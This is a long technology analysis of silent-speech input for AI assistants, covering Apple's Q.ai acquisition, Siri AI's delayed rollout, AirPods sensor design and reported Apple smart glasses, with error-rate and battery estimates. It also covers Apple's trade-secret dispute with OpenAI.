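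A trade secret is valuable information that a company takes care to keep confidential, such as the design of an unreleased product. Apple alleges that OpenAI extracted secrets about designs, manufacturing, testing and suppliers from former Apple employees, and that some of them brought prototypes to "show and tell" job interviews. OpenAI denies this and argues that Apple is trying to stop its employees from leaving. California law generally doesn't let companies ban staff from joining a competitor, so a trade secret claim is one of the few legal tools Apple has.

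Apple has done better than OpenAI in the early hearings. On 14 October the judge, Edward Davila, said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using Apple's information. He was more doubtful about a search of every device that might contain it. Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples" rather than 400. OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have the contents of devices belonging to 14 of the 400 employees copied for investigation, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*.

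Apple has since said that the court "ordered" OpenAI to stop using Apple's information, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026). The order and the agreement may be the same, because judges often turn an agreement between the parties into an order. Neither stops OpenAI from selling a speaker. OpenAI loses nothing if it needs none of Apple's secrets, as it told the court, but its engineers may have to redesign parts of the product if they did rely on them.

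OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of taking secrets itself and of going after suppliers that work with both companies, as AppleInsider's *OpenAI counter-sues Apple over trade secret theft* (2026) reports. OpenAI alleges that an employee who left Apple for OpenAI and later went back sent more than a hundred confidential files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it investigated and found no confidential OpenAI information.

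The allegation about suppliers matters more for the launch date. Slashdot's *OpenAI Says Apple Is Trying To Crush Its Hardware Ambitions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's accusation that Apple is "coercing and threatening" suppliers. According to Faisal, Apple allegedly demanded that suppliers identify which of their employees were working on OpenAI's projects. No court has tested the allegation, but if it is true, Apple's pressure could slow OpenAI down even if OpenAI never took anything from Apple. Faisal reports that the trial is set for July 2027, so a speaker released early that year would reach customers before a verdict.

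### A platform and an assistant

Google shares the work and the risk with its partners. Samsung has experience building small devices in large numbers, and the eyewear brands know how to make frames people want to wear. If Android XR develops as Android did on phones, buyers will eventually have many makers and prices to choose from. Dezeen's *Google and Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear frames by Gentle Monster* says more styles are expected, and UploadVR names Kering Eyewear as a future partner.

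For now, though, these glasses come from one hardware company and two eyewear brands, and they work with few Android phones. Google also can't fix every problem itself, because a fault might lie in Samsung's hardware, Google's software or the customer's phone. By contrast, Apple makes all three when someone uses AirPods with an iPhone.

Many people already use ChatGPT, so OpenAI doesn't have to persuade them to try a new assistant. But it has never made a consumer device, and it has to find suppliers, factory capacity and a way to handle repairs. Its former Apple employees know how to do this work, but they can't bring Apple's suppliers and shops with them. OpenAI also has no phone operating system, so if its speaker needs to read a user's messages or calendar on an iPhone, it will have to follow Apple's rules.

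OpenAI may have an advantage because it has no phone business to protect. Google's glasses are designed to work with a phone, and both Google and Samsung sell phones. OpenAI can design a device that replaces some of what people do on a phone without worrying about lost sales. It is unclear whether customers want such a device, particularly if they have to pay more than $300 for a speaker.

Google's advantages over Apple are glasses that are about to ship and a leading AI model, which Apple is relying on for Siri. OpenAI has an assistant that people seek out by name. Apple has the iPhone, many customers who already wear its earbuds, and suppliers experienced in making them. It also has the staff and patents of Q.ai, which Alphabet's and Samsung's investment funds had backed.

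### Silent input

If the passenger on the quiet train from the earlier example wore Google's audio glasses, they could tap the frame instead of saying "Hey Google", but they would still have to dictate "I'm back in town" aloud. Gemini's reply would come through speakers that Google describes as private, so the other passengers would hear the message but not the reply.

Izadi's May announcement mentions only voice and taps as ways to call up Gemini, and Dezeen describes voice as the main control. Neither mentions silent speech. A software update probably couldn't add it to the audio glasses, because their forward-facing camera can't capture the wearer's mouth. The glasses would need other sensors, such as the electrodes in Meta's patent application or a laser aimed at the cheek.

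Some tasks might not need full dictation. In Izadi's coffee example, Gemini handles most of the steps and the wearer only approves the order, so a sensor would only need to distinguish a mouthed "yes" from a mouthed "no". It would have to be very reliable, though, because even QuietSync's error rate of about three in 50 would lead to some unwanted orders.

The reports about OpenAI's speaker don't mention silent input either. Its hardware would suit the task better than Google's in one respect, because a camera on a table can face the user and could in principle read their lips. That is speculation based on the reported parts, and lip-reading would work only in decent light with the user facing the device. It would also be less useful than on a wearable, because someone alone in a kitchen can talk aloud. A portable speaker might, however, end up on a desk in a shared office.

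Either company could be working on silent speech in private. US patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, which is why Meta's February 2025 filing became public only in August 2026. Anything Google or OpenAI first filed after about June 2025 could still be secret, and OpenAI announced its purchase of io only shortly before then.

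## Silent commands to Siri

Apple has not said that Siri will accept silent speech either. Commentators, including Cult of Mac in *Apple acquires Q.ai in $2 billion bet on next-gen AI ‘silent speech’*, made that connection when Apple bought Q.ai. Even a sensor that read every word correctly would be only as useful as the assistant that received the words, and Apple has had a lot of trouble with Siri.

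### Siri in December 2026

Apple first showed a more personal Siri in June 2024 and took more than two years to release it. A year after that first showing, its executives said quality problems had made them switch to a more powerful architecture, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Release Delayed Siri Apple Intelligence Features in Spring 2026* (2025). Apple missed the spring 2026 date too. That February, MacRumors' *New Siri Runs Into Problems, Features Could Be Pushed to iOS 26.5* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of new problems in testing.

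Apple released its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, as an English-language beta on 14 September 2026 and promised five more languages for October (Apple, 2026). The assistant can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and carry out actions in apps. A waiting list delayed access for some people who installed iOS 27, according to TechRadar's *Got iOS 27 but can't find the new Siri*. On 26 October Apple announced that more languages were available, and updates released the same day added more Siri tools, according to *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates* (Washenko, 2026).

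Siri AI would not be available in China at launch while Apple dealt with regulatory requirements, according to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026). In the European Union, it would work on Macs and the Vision Pro but not on iPhones, iPads or watches, and Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) gave no date for a change. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, which it says would force it to give any rival assistant the same access to private data and the same control over apps. Apple says it offered to phase in a software intermediary over 18 months, but the European Commission refused. If silent commands depended on Siri AI, iPhone owners in the EU could not use them until the dispute was settled.

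Siri won't get more control of Apple's own apps until spring 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026), although developers testing iOS 27.3 can already have it handle some tasks. Levytam (2026), summarizing a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, writes in *Apple Could Turn Siri AI Into an Autonomous Agent in 2027* that a later version might keep working on a task between conversations. Apple has not announced this feature.

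### What Google supplies

In a joint statement in January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple's next AI models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Apple declined to disclose the terms, but earlier reports put the price at around $1 billion a year, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models*.

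By June Apple was stressing how little of Google's software it used. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, said Siri contained "none" of Google's assistant, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Both statements can be true because Apple built its own models and refined them on Gemini's answers, a technique called distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output.

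That explanation covers four of Apple's five models. The fifth and most capable handles complex reasoning and multi-step tasks, and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. MacRumors quotes an Apple executive as saying its quality is similar to that of Google's best models, but doesn't explain how Apple trained it. Apple describes all five as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". So Apple relied on Google to train its models and still needs Google's data centres for the hardest requests, though an iPhone doesn't pass Siri requests to the Gemini app. Apple says neither company can read users' data in those data centres.

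### One silent reminder

Suppose a manager in a meeting remembers that a colleague is waiting for the new budget. She is wearing earbuds with a face sensor, a product Apple has not announced, and she mouths, "Remind me to send Ben the new budget at four."

| Step | What Q.ai's technology could supply | What Siri has now |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the intention to speak | A sensor that detects the face preparing to form words | "Hey Siri", a button or a swipe |
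| Decoding the words | Text from skin movements | Speech recognition, which needs sound |
| Choosing an action | Nothing | Software that picks a model and an app |
| Asking for confirmation | Recognition of a mouthed "yes" or "no" | Questions by voice or on the screen |
| Answering in the ear | Nothing essential | A synthetic voice, played through AirPods |

Detecting that someone intends to speak to Siri is harder than detecting speech. Q.ai's idle mode is meant to catch the start of speech, but the manager might be mouthing "let's go" to someone across the table. The earbuds need some sign that the words are for Siri, such as a silent version of "Hey Siri" or a press on the earbud. Vision Pro users can already skip the wake phrase by looking at Siri and talking, according to Apple (2026), but ordinary earbuds can't detect where their wearer is looking.

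Q.ai's technology would contribute most to decoding silent requests into text. Apple's newest dictation model would be little help because it works from sound. Apple reports that human judges preferred that model's output to the old system's by 44.7% to 17.6%, but those gains are for spoken audio. Once a decoder had produced text, Siri could treat it like the typed requests it already accepts on a Mac.

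Siri might also help decode "Ben", the hardest word in the sentence. The name is easy to confuse with "men" or "pen", and a general language model has no information about this particular Ben. Siri can search the manager's messages and emails, so it could find that she wrote to a Ben about the budget that morning. Apple would have to connect that search to the decoder, and there is no evidence yet that it is trying to.

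Software that Apple calls the system orchestrator selects the action. According to MacRumors, it sends each request to a model on the device or in the cloud, depending on how complex the request is and how much personal information it needs. It also draws on an index of the user's content and a toolbox of actions that apps can perform. Developers add their apps' actions through a framework called App Intents, according to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*.

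A better face sensor would give Siri more accurate text, but Siri can misinterpret even a simple reminder when the text is perfect. "At four" could be when the manager wants the reminder or when Ben needs the file, and Siri also has to work out that she means the afternoon. If she dropped "Remind me to", the request would be much harder, because Siri would have to find the right version of the budget, attach it to a message and send it to the right Ben.

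Before saving the reminder, Siri could read it back in her ear and wait for a mouthed "yes". A test version of Siri from July already asked permission before taking data from another company's app, such as the battery level of an electric car, according to 9to5Mac's *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*. The final answer, "I'll remind you at four", needs only the earbud's speaker.

### What mistakes would cost

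QuietSync, the Microsoft system that recognizes 12 silent commands, was right about 94% of the time. At that rate, someone who gives 20 commands a day would see slightly more than one error a day on average. The figures below assume 20 commands a day and errors that fall at random.

| Accuracy per command | Average mistakes per day | Days with at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 1.2 | 71% |
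| 98% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 99.5% | 0.1 | 10% |

At 94% accuracy, the wearer would see about 36 mistakes a month. Most people would forgive a song skipped by mistake that often, but not a call to the wrong person.

Longer requests are more likely to contain an error. If the decoder gets each of the manager's ten words right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right about 60% of the time. Siri could set a usable reminder from just five of them, "remind", "send", "Ben", "budget" and "four", and at the same accuracy the decoder would get all five right 77% of the time. But names and times are harder to guess from context than "me" and "the". If the decoder got each of the five important words right 92% of the time and each of the other five 98%, its average would still be 95%, but the reminder would be usable only 66% of the time.

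Siri also makes errors. Suppose the earbuds detect 97% of silent commands, the decoder decodes 94% of those correctly, and Siri picks the right action for 97% of the commands it receives. Multiplied together, these rates give 88% success, or more than two failures in 20 commands. Halving the decoder's errors would still leave nearly two failures in 20.

All this assumes that the wearer meant to give a command, but the sensor would also pick up her movements as she eats lunch and chats to colleagues. If the software decides every three seconds whether she is addressing Siri, it would make 1,200 decisions during an hour of chewing and talking. At 99% accuracy, it would start Siri by mistake 12 times. If she also gave 20 real commands that day, more than a third of Siri's activations would be false. To keep false starts to one a day, the software would have to be right 99.92% of the time.

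Apple could use the microphones to help distinguish silent commands from other facial movements. If they pick up the wearer's voice, she is probably talking to another person, and the software can ignore her face. That wouldn't help with chewing, which is nearly as quiet as mouthing words. Requiring a deliberate press would deal with both talking and chewing, but it would make the feature less hands-free. Apple could also make the detector stricter, but it would then miss more real commands, and the wearer would have to repeat them.

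Siri could prevent most wrong actions by reading each command back and asking the wearer to confirm it. Suppose the decoder misreads 6% of commands and confuses "yes" with "no" 2% of the time. If the wearer always notices a wrong command, it goes through only when the decoder also misreads her "no". That happens for 0.12% of commands, or about once in six weeks at 20 commands a day. Confirming commands would take a minute a day at three seconds each, and the decoder would also cancel a correct command every two or three days by misreading a "yes".

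A sensible design would therefore ask the user to confirm a command only when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. It would confirm a payment, for example, but not a request to skip a song. Apple's engineers worried about such mistakes with spoken requests long before the company bought Q.ai. Wccftech quotes Gurman as reporting concerns inside Apple that Siri might fail "in health or banking apps", where it has to be precise.

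### Do people want to talk silently?

The case for silent commands rests on the idea that people avoid voice assistants because others can hear them. In *Apple's new acquisition could solve my biggest AI problem*, a columnist for the Apple news site 9to5Mac writes that he often uses chatbots but almost never by voice, because he is usually near his family or strangers in a coffee shop. He types instead, which he finds slow, and would rather speak if he could do it without becoming "that guy" who talks to himself.

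That is one person who writes about gadgets for a living, but research has found a similar reluctance. *Privacy Concerns for Use of Voice Activated Personal Assistant in the Public Space* (Easwara Moorthy and Vu, 2015) found that people were less inclined to use a voice assistant in public than in private, and more careful with personal information. The study predates AirPods and chatbots, and it measured what people said they would do. It also doesn't show that people would switch to mouthing commands if they could. Mouthing a private message stops others from hearing it and avoids disturbing them. It may reduce embarrassment less, since a person who visibly mouths words at nobody also looks odd.

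People can already control a phone quietly by typing, tapping an earbud or turning down the volume with a button, and some AirPods let them answer Siri with a nod. These methods are hard for silent speech to improve on when the command is short. Pressing an earbud to pause a song takes about a second and works almost every time, so a mouthed "pause" would have to be extremely reliable to be worth the trouble. A nod can also replace a mouthed "yes", and the device doesn't have to read speech to detect it.

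Longer requests are a better case for silent speech because people can mouth words much faster than they can type them. At 36 words a minute, the average in the phone typing study by Palin and colleagues, the manager's ten-word reminder takes about 17 seconds. Mouthing it takes four, plus perhaps three for Siri to read it back. If she repeats the whole request whenever any word is wrong, the average time depends on the decoder:

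| Errors per word | Chance that all ten words are right | Average time, including repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 12.2%, the best published dictation result | 27% | 26 seconds |
| 8% | 43% | 16 seconds |
| 5% | 60% | 12 seconds |
| 2% | 82% | 9 seconds |

By this measure, silent speech overtakes typing when the error rate falls to about 8%. The comparison is as crude as the earlier one with Meta's wristband. It leaves out the time the manager needs to get her phone out, but also the fact that she could write "Ben, budget" on her agenda in two seconds.

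Silent speech helps when a person's hands are busy and other people are close by, for instance on a crowded bus with one hand on the rail and the other holding a child's. Someone cooking alone can just talk to Siri. Silent speech would also help people who can't speak aloud at all. They would have more reason than most to put up with its errors, though many would also find it hard to correct them by typing or tapping.

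## AirPods: whispers, noise and silent control

Commentators suggest AirPods more often than any other device for Q.ai's technology. AirPods already have microphones, speakers and a link to Siri, and many people wear them for hours a day. A face sensor could make calls clearer in noisy places. It could also recognize whispers, which is harder, or silent commands and dictation, which is harder still. Apple has not announced any of these uses for Q.ai's technology.

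### What AirPods do now

The newest model, AirPods 5, went on sale on 18 September 2026 from $129. Its noise cancellation uses microphones to sample outside sound and plays an opposing sound wave into the ear. In its own tests, Apple (2026) found that this removes up to 50% more noise than the previous model. Noise cancellation only helps the wearer hear, so the person on the other end of a call still hears whatever the microphones pick up.

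Live Translation, which plays a foreign speaker's words in the wearer's language, now works on every current model. The wearer starts it by pressing both stems or asking Siri. Apple's *Buy AirPods 5* page lists nine languages, counting Mandarin once, and says the feature needs an iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence.

AirPods also accept one kind of silent command. When Siri asks a question, the wearer can nod for yes or shake their head for no, which Apple describes as a way to respond "discreetly". Another feature lowers the music when the wearer starts talking, so the earbuds already have some way to tell the wearer's voice from other people's.

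### Clearer calls

An earbud usually has more than one microphone. Sound from the wearer's mouth reaches them at slightly different times, so software can strengthen sound from that direction. It can also filter out noise that doesn't resemble speech. These methods work well against a fan or an engine but less well against someone talking at the next table, because that sound is also speech.

A bone-conduction sensor helps distinguish the wearer's voice from other people's. When the wearer talks, vibrations from the vocal cords travel through the skull and jaw to the ear, where a small motion sensor can detect them. Other people's voices arrive through the air and barely shake the sensor. AirPods have had such a sensor, which Apple calls a speech-detecting accelerometer, since the first model in 2016. But the vibrations sound muffled, and consonants such as "s" and "f" hardly register because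 the vocal cords don't produce them, so the sensor is better at detecting when the wearer is talking than at capturing what they say.

Q.ai's technology would use facial movement for the same purpose. The sensor records when the cheek moves as it does in speech, and the software keeps the parts of the microphone signal that match those moments and drops the rest.

Suppose a woman on a station platform says "I'll be there at six", stops while a loudspeaker announces a delay, and adds "maybe seven". Her cheek is still during the announcement, so the software mutes the announcement. At 100 to 200 frames a second, the sensor can detect when each phrase starts and ends to within 5 or 10 milliseconds. The face also starts to move before any sound comes out, so the software could let sound through in time to catch the "s" of "seven", which a bone-conduction sensor might miss.

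Timing alone doesn't help if the announcement overlaps with her words, because the software would let both through. In that case, *Facial movements wake up wearable* proposes using the words recognized from her face to clean the audio. If her facial movements suggest that she said "seven", the software can favour the sounds that fit that word. This requires identifying words, which is much harder than detecting that someone is talking.

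| What happens | Microphones | Bone-conduction sensor | Laser sensor facing the cheek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer talks | Full sound, plus noise | Muffled sound | Movement, but no usable sound |
| A neighbour talks | Unwanted speech | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| The wearer whispers | Faint sound | Almost nothing | Movement |
| The wearer mouths words | Almost nothing | No speech sound | Movement |
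| The wearer chews | Some noise | Strong vibration | Movement that may resemble speech |

Making calls clearer is the easiest use for a face sensor, but probably not the most valuable. When people talk aloud, the accelerometer in existing AirPods already supplies most of the timing information. Q.ai has not published a test showing how much its sensor would add.

### Whispers

The case for a face sensor is stronger when the wearer whispers, because the vocal cords no longer vibrate and the bone-conduction sensor has little to detect. A whisper is also harder for the microphones to pick up over other voices. Suppose the wearer and a neighbour are talking equally loudly, with the wearer's mouth 12.5 cm from the earbud and the neighbour's 1 metre away. The wearer's voice is 18 decibels louder at the microphone because it is closer. A whisper may be about 25 decibels quieter than normal speech,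 so if the wearer whispered, the neighbour's voice would be about 7 decibels louder. The example ignores echoes and the direction each person is facing, but it shows why a whisper that a phone could recognize in a bedroom might be lost on a train.

Facial movement doesn't fade as the voice gets quieter, so it can supply some of what the microphone misses. "Pan" and "can" sound similar in noise, but the lips close only for "pan", and closing them may also move the cheek. "Tan" and "can" differ mainly in tongue position, so the system would have to rely on the sound of the breath to tell them apart. Q.ai's patent allows for using a microphone with the optical sensor, and the combination should work better than either alone.

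Whispers could also make the system easier to train. Q.ai plans to calibrate the sensor while the wearer talks aloud. In a quiet room, the software could use whispers instead, since whispering probably moves the face more like silent speech does.

This use fits Apple's statement best, but it gives the wearer only partial privacy because someone in the next seat may still hear a whisper.

### Silent commands and dictation

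When the wearer only mouths words, the system has to rely on the face sensor alone, because the microphone can't help. Mouthed commands would also have to compete with the stem controls, which on the $149 version of AirPods 5 include a swipe to change the volume.

Silent commands would be more useful for requests that have no obvious gesture, such as "read my last message" or "how long until my stop?" Twenty or thirty of these would be too many to learn as presses, but a recognizer could handle them. AESSI, which uses sensors around the ears, recognized 25 sentences with 98% accuracy. But its electrodes touched the skin and its users had already spent hours training it, so a laser in an earbud might do worse.

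The wearer would also need a way to start the system. The patent suggests opening the mouth slightly, blinking or making a set sequence of movements, for instance with the tongue. A sensor in an AirPods stem probably couldn't detect blinks because it would have no view of the eyes, and people open their mouths all day, so pressing the stem would be more reliable.

Dictation is the least likely of these uses. The best published system, which uses electrodes on the face and neck, still gets about one word in eight wrong. A sensor in an earbud would have a poorer view of the lips and chin, which would matter more for longer messages.

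The patent also contains an idea that would suit Live Translation. If the software recognizes a word from the wearer's face before they voice it, it could translate the word early and play the translation when the listener would have heard the original. This might work for "yes" or "thank you", but it is less plausible for whole sentences because languages order words differently. A German sentence may end with its main verb, which an English listener needs near the beginning, and recognizing words a fraction of a second early wouldn't solve that.

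### A sensor in the stem

In its patent, Q.ai names AirPods as headphones whose stem could hold the sensor, though the sensor would be farther from the skin and have a narrower view. UploadVR also suggests that the technology could go in AirPods stems.

The narrower view may not matter much. At a distance d, a sensor with a viewing angle θ covers a circle with this area:

A = π × (d × tan(θ/2))²

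A sensor 1.5 cm from the cheek with a 60° view covers about 2.4 cm², as does one 5 cm away with a 20° view. That is well above the patent's minimum of 1 cm².

Collecting enough light is a bigger problem. A stem hangs beside the jaw, so the sensor would point forwards along the cheek instead of straight at it. Suppose it is 5 cm from the target and views the skin at 70° from head-on. If the skin scatters light like a matte surface, the sensor would collect about 3% as much light as one with the same lens that faces the skin directly from 1.5 cm away. The greater distance reduces the light to about one-eleventh, and the angle reduces that to about a third.

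At 200 frames a second, Apple couldn't compensate with a longer exposure alone. The patent's laboratory exposure is 1/4000 of a second, and making it 32 times longer gives 8 milliseconds, but a new frame starts every 5 milliseconds. The longer exposure would also blur the speckle as the face moved. A brighter laser would avoid these problems but use more power, and it would have to stay within eye-safety limits. A more sensitive camera or a slower frame rate might also help.

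#### Battery and heat

The earbud would have to process the images itself. A camera that takes 200 images a second, each with 1.5 million pixels, produces 2.4 gigabits a second at one byte per pixel, about 800 times the maximum speed of a classic Bluetooth link. Q.ai's patent therefore suggests using hardware in or beside the camera chip to reduce the images to a smaller set of numbers, which the phone would turn into words.

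AirPods have little power to spare. The $149 AirPods 5 play for up to five hours with noise cancellation on, an hour longer than the previous model. A face sensor that increased the earbud's power use by a quarter would bring that back down to four hours.

That assumes the sensor runs all the time. For silent commands, it could stay idle most of the day. If it were active 10% of the time and used a tenth as much power when idle, battery life would fall by only about 14 minutes. These figures are illustrative, but they show that commands could use much less power than cleaning up a long call, during which the sensor would have to stay active.

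Almost all the power an earbud uses turns into heat, so a quarter more power means roughly a quarter more heat in a small object that sits against the skin. This is another reason to do most of the processing on the phone. Apple has experience with body sensors in earbuds, since the AirPods Pro 3 measure heart rate, according to its 2025 press release on Business Wire.

#### Hair and position

Hair is a worse problem for an earbud than for a sensor on an arm beside the cheek, because the earbud's line of sight to the cheek passes through sideburns and any loose hair. A scarf or hood could block it completely. The earbud would need to detect the blockage and fall back on its microphones, or it would seem to stop working in cold weather.

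People also put earbuds in at slightly different angles. If the stem turns by 5°, a laser aimed at skin 5 cm away lands 4.4 mm from its previous target. Jaw movement changes the shape of the ear canal, so the earbud may also shift while its owner is talking.

Q.ai's patent suggests prompting the user to move the sensor until it lines up with the cheek. That is reasonable for a headset with an adjustable arm, but people are unlikely to tolerate it every time they put in an AirPod. Software could instead choose the most useful laser spots after each fitting, which the patent also proposes. A second sensor in the other earbud would add readings from the other cheek but would use more power.

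### The camera AirPods

Apple is also reportedly developing AirPods with cameras, which are easy to confuse with a Q.ai product. The cameras would face outwards and let Siri interpret the wearer's surroundings. In an example from McNeal's *Apple's camera-equipped AirPods could launch alongside the foldable iPhone* (2026), someone looking at a pile of ingredients could ask for a dinner idea. MacRumors' *Apple's Camera-Equipped AirPods Coming in Late 2027 Alongside 20th Anniversary iPhone* (2026) places the cameras in the stem and lists reminders and better walking directions as other possible uses. The wearer wouldn't be able to take photos or videos with the cameras.

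The reported launch date has changed several times. Almost all the dates come from Mark Gurman of Bloomberg.

| Date in 2026 | What Gurman reported |
|---|---|
| May | Advanced testing, with mass production to begin soon |
| June | Delayed from 2026 to late 2027 |
| Early August | Possible launch in September 2026 |
| 19 August | Launch in 2027 |
| 9 September | Apple had planned to show them that day, but moved the launch to 2027 |

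Some of the confusion comes from there being two models. The model code-named B798, a new generation of AirPods Pro, slipped to 2027. The August report of an earlier launch was about B790, a version of the AirPods Pro 3 with cameras, according to MacRumors' *AirPods With Cameras Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2026).

On 17 August, Apple supplied the best evidence that the product exists. A release candidate (a nearly finished version) of macOS 26.7 contained a short video of a man holding up a book and asking Siri to remember it. Siri's voice-over says "your world becomes savable", according to 9to5Mac's *AirPods with cameras get their clearest leak yet*. The leak made a September launch look likely, but two days later Gurman reported that Apple had dropped B790 from its plans for 2026.

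Apple showed no camera AirPods at its September event, which Kabir (2026) noted with some relief in *There was no sign of the rumoured AirPods with camera*. That day, MacRumors' *AirPods With Cameras Were Supposed to Debut Today, Now Delayed* (2026) relayed Gurman's report that Apple had pushed the launch back to 2027. MacRumors' *Apple's Camera AirPods Not Launching Until 2027 Despite Leaked Video* (2026) says Apple no longer plans to release B790 at all, while 9to5Mac's *Here’s everything we learned about AirPods with cameras this week* says it is unclear which model will ship.

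Software seems to be the main cause of the delay. According to McNeal's summary of the June report, the delay came from Apple's struggles with AI, which also held up Siri. WIRED's *Why Apple Might Put Cameras Into Its Next AirPods* cites an unnamed source who said the hardware was ready. The August report also cited supply chain problems, so the hardware may have been less ready than WIRED's source thought.

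The code in macOS 26.7 shows how different these cameras are from Q.ai's sensor:

| | Camera AirPods | Q.ai's sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Outwards, at the surroundings | Inwards, at the cheek |
| What it records | Infrared images of objects and places | Laser speckle on the skin |
| Image size | 640 × 640 pixels, or 320 × 320 in a low-resolution mode | About 1.5 million pixels before cropping |
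| When it records | On request, at a set rate, or after a change such as a turn of the head | 20 times a second when idle, 100 to 200 when active |
| Purpose | To give Siri information about the surroundings | To detect words |

The low-resolution mode can also start when someone nearby speaks or the wearer leaves a defined area. A light would show other people when the earbud was capturing images.

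Wccftech's *A Neat Little Theory Links Apple’s Acquisition Of Q.ai* describes a theory that connects the two technologies, in which the infrared cameras could read silent speech and whispers from small facial movements. The article presents this as a theory, not as information from Apple or its suppliers. It also notes that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo was predicting AirPods with infrared cameras in 2024, well before Apple bought Q.ai, so the project can't have started because of the purchase.

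The theory also has a technical problem. A camera aimed at a book in front of the wearer would capture the cheek only at the edge of its view, if at all, and the leaked code describes occasional images of the surroundings, not rapid recording of speckle. Apple could add a second, inward-facing sensor with its own laser. But the cameras will already use space and power in the stem, so Q.ai's technology may be harder to fit into the first camera AirPods than into an ordinary pair.

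## Apple's planned glasses and the Vision Pro

Apple has not announced any smart glasses. Nearly everything known about them comes from Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, who reports that Apple plans to unveil its first pair in June 2027 and start selling it by the end of that year. The Vision Pro headset has been on sale since February 2024 and already has cameras pointed at the wearer's lower face. Silent speech would be more useful on the glasses, but the headset has far more room for the necessary hardware.

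### The reported glasses

Gurman gave his fullest description of the glasses on 15 November 2026. They have no augmented reality display, which would overlay images on the wearer's view, and rely on a recent iPhone to run apps, according to Inquisitr's *Apple plans iPhone-tethered smart glasses for 2027, Bloomberg reports* (2026). Apple employees call them "AirPods for your face". The glasses handle calls, messages, music and reminders, and their cameras let Siri identify a building or translate a sign.

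The glasses prototypes rely on a phone for most of their processing because their own processor, based on older Apple Watch chips, is modest. They run a cut-down version of the Vision Pro's operating system. When the phone isn't nearby, some functions still work over Wi-Fi, but third-party apps don't. The earliest prototypes needed a cable to a battery pack and an iPhone, according to Road to VR's *Apple Reportedly Accelerates Smart Glasses Development Amid Wider Push for AI Hardware*, but newer ones hold all their parts in the frame.

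Apple seems to care a lot about how the glasses look. *Apple's Smart Glasses Strategy Hinges on Siri and iPhone Apps* (Charlton, 2026) reports that the prototypes are slightly thinner than the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta. MacRumors' *Apple Glasses Reportedly Launching in 'Late 2027' With These Features* lists two rectangular frames and two oval or round ones, in colours including black, ocean blue and light brown. It also says Gurman doesn't expect Apple to add a display for at least a few years.

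Reports about what the cameras will do have changed. In April 2026 an inside source told MacRumors that one camera would take photos and videos and another, with a wide-angle lens, would read hand gestures (MacRumors' *Apple's AI Smart Glasses Likely to Support Hand Gesture Controls* (2026)). By November, Inquisitr had relayed a report that the cameras would only supply information to AI and accessibility features. The April source may have been right at the time, because Apple was still debating the cameras' role in July.

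### How the launch date moved

Gurman's dates have come almost full circle:

| When he reported it | Apple's plan |
|---|---|
| By April 2025 | Debut in 2027 |
| May 2025 | Ready by the end of 2026 |
| April 2026 | Unveiling in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| May 2026 | Launch at the end of 2027 |
| July 2026 | Unveiling in June 2027, sales in late 2027 |
| November 2026 | The same dates, but late software puts both at risk |

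Tom's Guide's *Apple smart glasses* gives the 2027 forecast. iDownloadBlog's *Apple smart glasses coming in 2026* describes Apple speeding up work to meet the earlier target. The Decoder's *Apple is building smart glasses without a display* gives the April 2026 plan. When the date slipped again, Gurman wrote of "some bumps on the road to Apple becoming an eyewear giant", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Despite Google's AI glasses push, Apple's answer is now expected in 2027*.

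Apple delayed the glasses partly because its engineers and marketers wanted more time to refine the product and what the company would say about privacy, according to MacTrast's *Apple to Debut Privacy-Focused Smart Glasses at WWDC 2027*. They had seen Meta's camera glasses become notorious for secret filming. The Next Web's *Apple targets WWDC 2027 for smart glasses* reports that courtrooms across New York State have banned smart glasses and that the cruise line Royal Caribbean has barred them from its casinos, restrooms and children's areas.

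Apple's planned safeguards include analysing images on the glasses or the phone instead of on a company's servers, leaving out facial recognition, and not having contractors review footage. Apple has also tried cameras that can't record and a prototype with no camera. In July, MacRumors' *Apple Planning to Unveil Privacy-Focused Smart Glasses at WWDC 2027* (2026) reported Gurman's view that Apple would probably keep the cameras and add protections.

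The other reason, and probably the bigger one, is software, including the late arrival of the new Siri, which ChannelNews blames in the headline of *Apple Smart Glasses Pushed To Late 2027 As Siri Delays Bite* (2026). In November, Gurman said much of the hardware was nearly final but the software threatened the dates. He had also written in May 2025, in an article carried by Fortune, that Apple's AI had to improve vastly before the company could sell a compelling AI device. Apple insiders had some reason to emphasize privacy, since it is a more flattering explanation than unfinished software. But new privacy hardware does take time to design, and Chen's *Apple’s smart glasses delay reportedly stems in part from major privacy concerns* (2026) presents privacy as only part of the cause.

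### Ordering a coffee without a screen

According to Gurman, the main feature is using Siri to operate iPhone apps while the phone stays in a pocket. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Apple’s first smart glasses will reportedly put Siri and iPhone apps front* that a wearer could order a Starbucks coffee, book an Uber, reserve a table through OpenTable or buy cinema tickets. Developers would add Siri controls to their existing iPhone apps and wouldn't have to write separate ones for the glasses. Apple has begun testing the necessary tools in iOS 27.3.

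Keverenge points out that Google has demonstrated similar orders and that Meta has promised an agent for its glasses, so Apple's advantage would have to come from the number of apps and how much Siri can do in each.

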